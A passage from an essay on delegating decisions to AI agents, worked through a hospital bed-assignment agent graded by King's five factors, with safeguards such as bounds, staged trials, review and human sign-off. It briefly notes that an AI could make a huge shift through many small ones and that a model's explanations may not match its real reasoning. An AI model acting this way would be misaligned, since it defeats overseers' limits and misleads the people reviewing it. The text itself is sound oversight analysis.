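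Red-teaming is a polycentric problem because a specialist who spends the week on biological risks can't also spend it on cyberattacks, and two teams may find the same fault. Yet Caputo thinks it is reasonable to delegate, because AI may be better at the analysis and less attached to its own guesses about where the dangers are. He would require explanations and "human sign-off on huge shifts". This is the third version of the rule, which seems right for this task.

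Deciding what counts as a huge shift is hard. As in Fuller's aluminium example, the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effects. Moving two people off a team of three may matter more than moving ten off a team of fifty. An AI could also make a huge shift through many small ones. The demand for true reasons is also hard to meet, because a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about a model's reasons than we can learn about officials' motives. He calls the analysis preliminary and leaves precise decision rules to later work.

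### Choosing a grade for a hospital-bed agent

King's five factors, which he devised for judges, can come closer to a decision rule if each one limits how far an agent may act alone. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to assign its 300 ward beds and 12 intensive care beds. Another hospital might get different answers.

The first factor is the mandate, which the agent would get from the hospital's board. The board has approved and published priorities for ward beds, so the agent has clear instructions there. The board has left admission to intensive care to the doctors, and the agent has no authority to refuse anyone.

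The second is the degree of polycentricity. On the wards, most strong interactions come from infectious patients and beds that surgeons need the next day. Staff can list these interactions and turn them into bounds. In intensive care, a single admission may cancel an operation and delay an ambulance transfer, and the list of interactions changes every hour.

The next limit is access to information. The agent reads every patient's record, which the bed manager has no time to do, but it has no access to what a nurse has noticed and not written down. The hospital can partly fix this on the wards by letting any nurse put a hold on a move. In intensive care, doctors depend much more on what they see at the bedside.

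Testing relative competence means comparing the agent with whoever does the job now. The hospital runs the agent for three months without acting on its plans. Senior staff then compare those plans with what the managers did, without knowing which is which. They judge the agent's ward plans better on most nights. For intensive care, they can't agree on what would have been best, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent or the managers did better.

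In a hospital, the fifth factor, the flexibility of remedies, is the ability to correct a mistake. Staff can usually reverse a ward move within hours, although moving a frail patient at night has its own risks. But a patient refused intensive care may die before anyone reviews the decision.

| Factor | Highest grade for ward beds | Highest grade for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Acts alone | Proposes options |
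| Degree of polycentricity | Acts within bounds | Proposes options |
| Access to information | Acts within bounds | Proposes options |
| Relative competence | Acts alone | Proposes options |
| Ability to correct mistakes | Acts within bounds | Proposes options |

Since King's factors have no set weights, a cautious hospital could go by the lowest grade in each column. The agent would then act within set bounds on the wards and propose options in intensive care. But if the bed manager made far more mistakes than the agent, the hospital might do better to accept a weakness on another factor, which this rule wouldn't allow.

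The degree of polycentricity only partly determines the grade here. If the ward records were three hours out of date, the agent should only advise, even though the coupling would be the same.

Giving the two areas different grades also fails to account for how they interact. Patients leave intensive care for a ward, so when the agent fills the last suitable ward bed, intensive care doctors can no longer move a patient out. The agent would have stayed within its bounds but still made part of a decision reserved for doctors. To prevent this, the hospital could require the agent to ask before filling any of the last three ward beds suitable for a patient leaving intensive care.

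### Safeguards for each grade

An agent that only advises still needs testing, because people may rely on its estimates more than they intend to. Bello y Villarino recommends giving legal weight only to systems that have made reliable predictions in real conditions over several years. Testing on old records isn't enough, since developers can keep adjusting a system until it fits them. The hospital could record each predicted length of stay when the agent makes it and later compare it with the actual stay.

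The options the agent proposes should differ in what they sacrifice. If three plans all move the same eleven patients, the manager has nothing to choose between. She could ask for the best plan by urgency, the best by waiting time and the one that moves the fewest people, each with a list of who would lose by it. Bello y Villarino uses an example from education to show why an objective shouldn't hide options. One policy would improve the results of both rich and poor pupils by 10%. Another, at the same cost, would improve rich pupils' results by 7% and poor pupils' by 9%. A system told to consider only policies that reduce inequality would show ministers only the second. He would let them see both, with the first policy's conflict with the objective clearly marked, since they might choose it and reduce inequality in some other way.

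He also wants officials to give fuller reasons when they depart from the advice of a proven system. This would create a useful record, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. A manager at the end of a twelve-hour shift may accept a plan she doubts because accepting it takes one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be fairer.

An agent acting within bounds makes small trial changes and has a limit on how much it may change at once. Similarly, SCOOT, a British traffic-control system that dates from around 1980, adjusts signals by a few seconds at a time as traffic changes, while separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights regardless of the software's output. The hospital could start with one ward for two weeks. But a small trial can mislead in a coupled system, because the other wards can absorb the overflow from one ward but perhaps not from ten.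 It would be safer to expand in stages and stop if problems grow faster than the number of wards.

A limit of three moves an hour still allows 72 a day, so the hospital needs a daily limit as well. But a tight limit can block improvements that require several changes together, such as swapping the two Timken pictures. An agent that finds a good plan beyond its limit should be able to propose it to a person.

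An agent should act alone only where its mistakes would do little harm or where something outside its control keeps them small, as at the traffic lights. A hospital that let an agent assign beds alone anyway would need staff who could take over, and they might have to assign beds by hand one night a month to stay in practice.

Scheduled review suits every grade. For example, the agent's authority could expire every six months unless the board renews it. The review should cover the objective as well as the results, and include people from services that the objective doesn't mention. Reviews need to be more frequent where harm builds up faster. Six months may be fine for ward moves, but the clinic that lost its home visits would have needed a review within weeks.

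### When the approver can't follow the plan

Several of these safeguards end with a person approving or rejecting the AI's plan, and that person may understand a plan whose parts affect one another no better than the AI does. Suppose the agent proposes 40 moves and the manager has 21 minutes to review them. At three minutes a move, she can check seven. If four of the 40 are mistakes and she picks her seven at random, she will miss all four about 45% of the time. This estimate assumes she would recognise any mistake she checked, but a move can look sensible on its own and be wrong because of another move she didn't check.

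Rost gives a reason to expect other checks to fail at the same time. Institutions normally rely on several, such as demanding reasons, imposing penalties and removing people from office. All of these require overseers who can tell good decisions from bad, so they are less independent than they seem. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people and abilities far beyond theirs. A bed agent is a much milder case, and the hospital has other ways to find out whether it works. But a manager who can't follow the agent's plan can't tell an inquiry much about why she approved it, and she may be blamed for a decision she didn't really make.

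However, the approver can check the plan without solving the problem again. A separate program can confirm that the plan breaks no rules and recalculate its totals. She can then spend her 21 minutes on what the program can't check, such as the five patients who lose most and whether the plan's priorities make sense tonight. She can also pick a placement that looks odd and ask for the best plan without it. If the new plan is nearly as good, she can safely change the placement. If it is much worse, she can see which patients would be worse off.

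She can also rely on the agent's record. Rost discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can reasonably follow an authority without understanding its reasoning if following it has served them well. They must be able to judge the record for themselves, so the hospital should choose the measures, such as how many moves staff had to reverse within a day and how long patients waited to leave intensive care. At least some should be measures that the agent does not optimize.

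None of this helps much with a new kind of plan when nobody can say who would lose from it. Requiring a signature then does little except provide someone to blame. The hospital would do better to ask its staff to approve something they can understand, such as a simpler rule for ordering patients, or using the same agent on one ward instead of ten.
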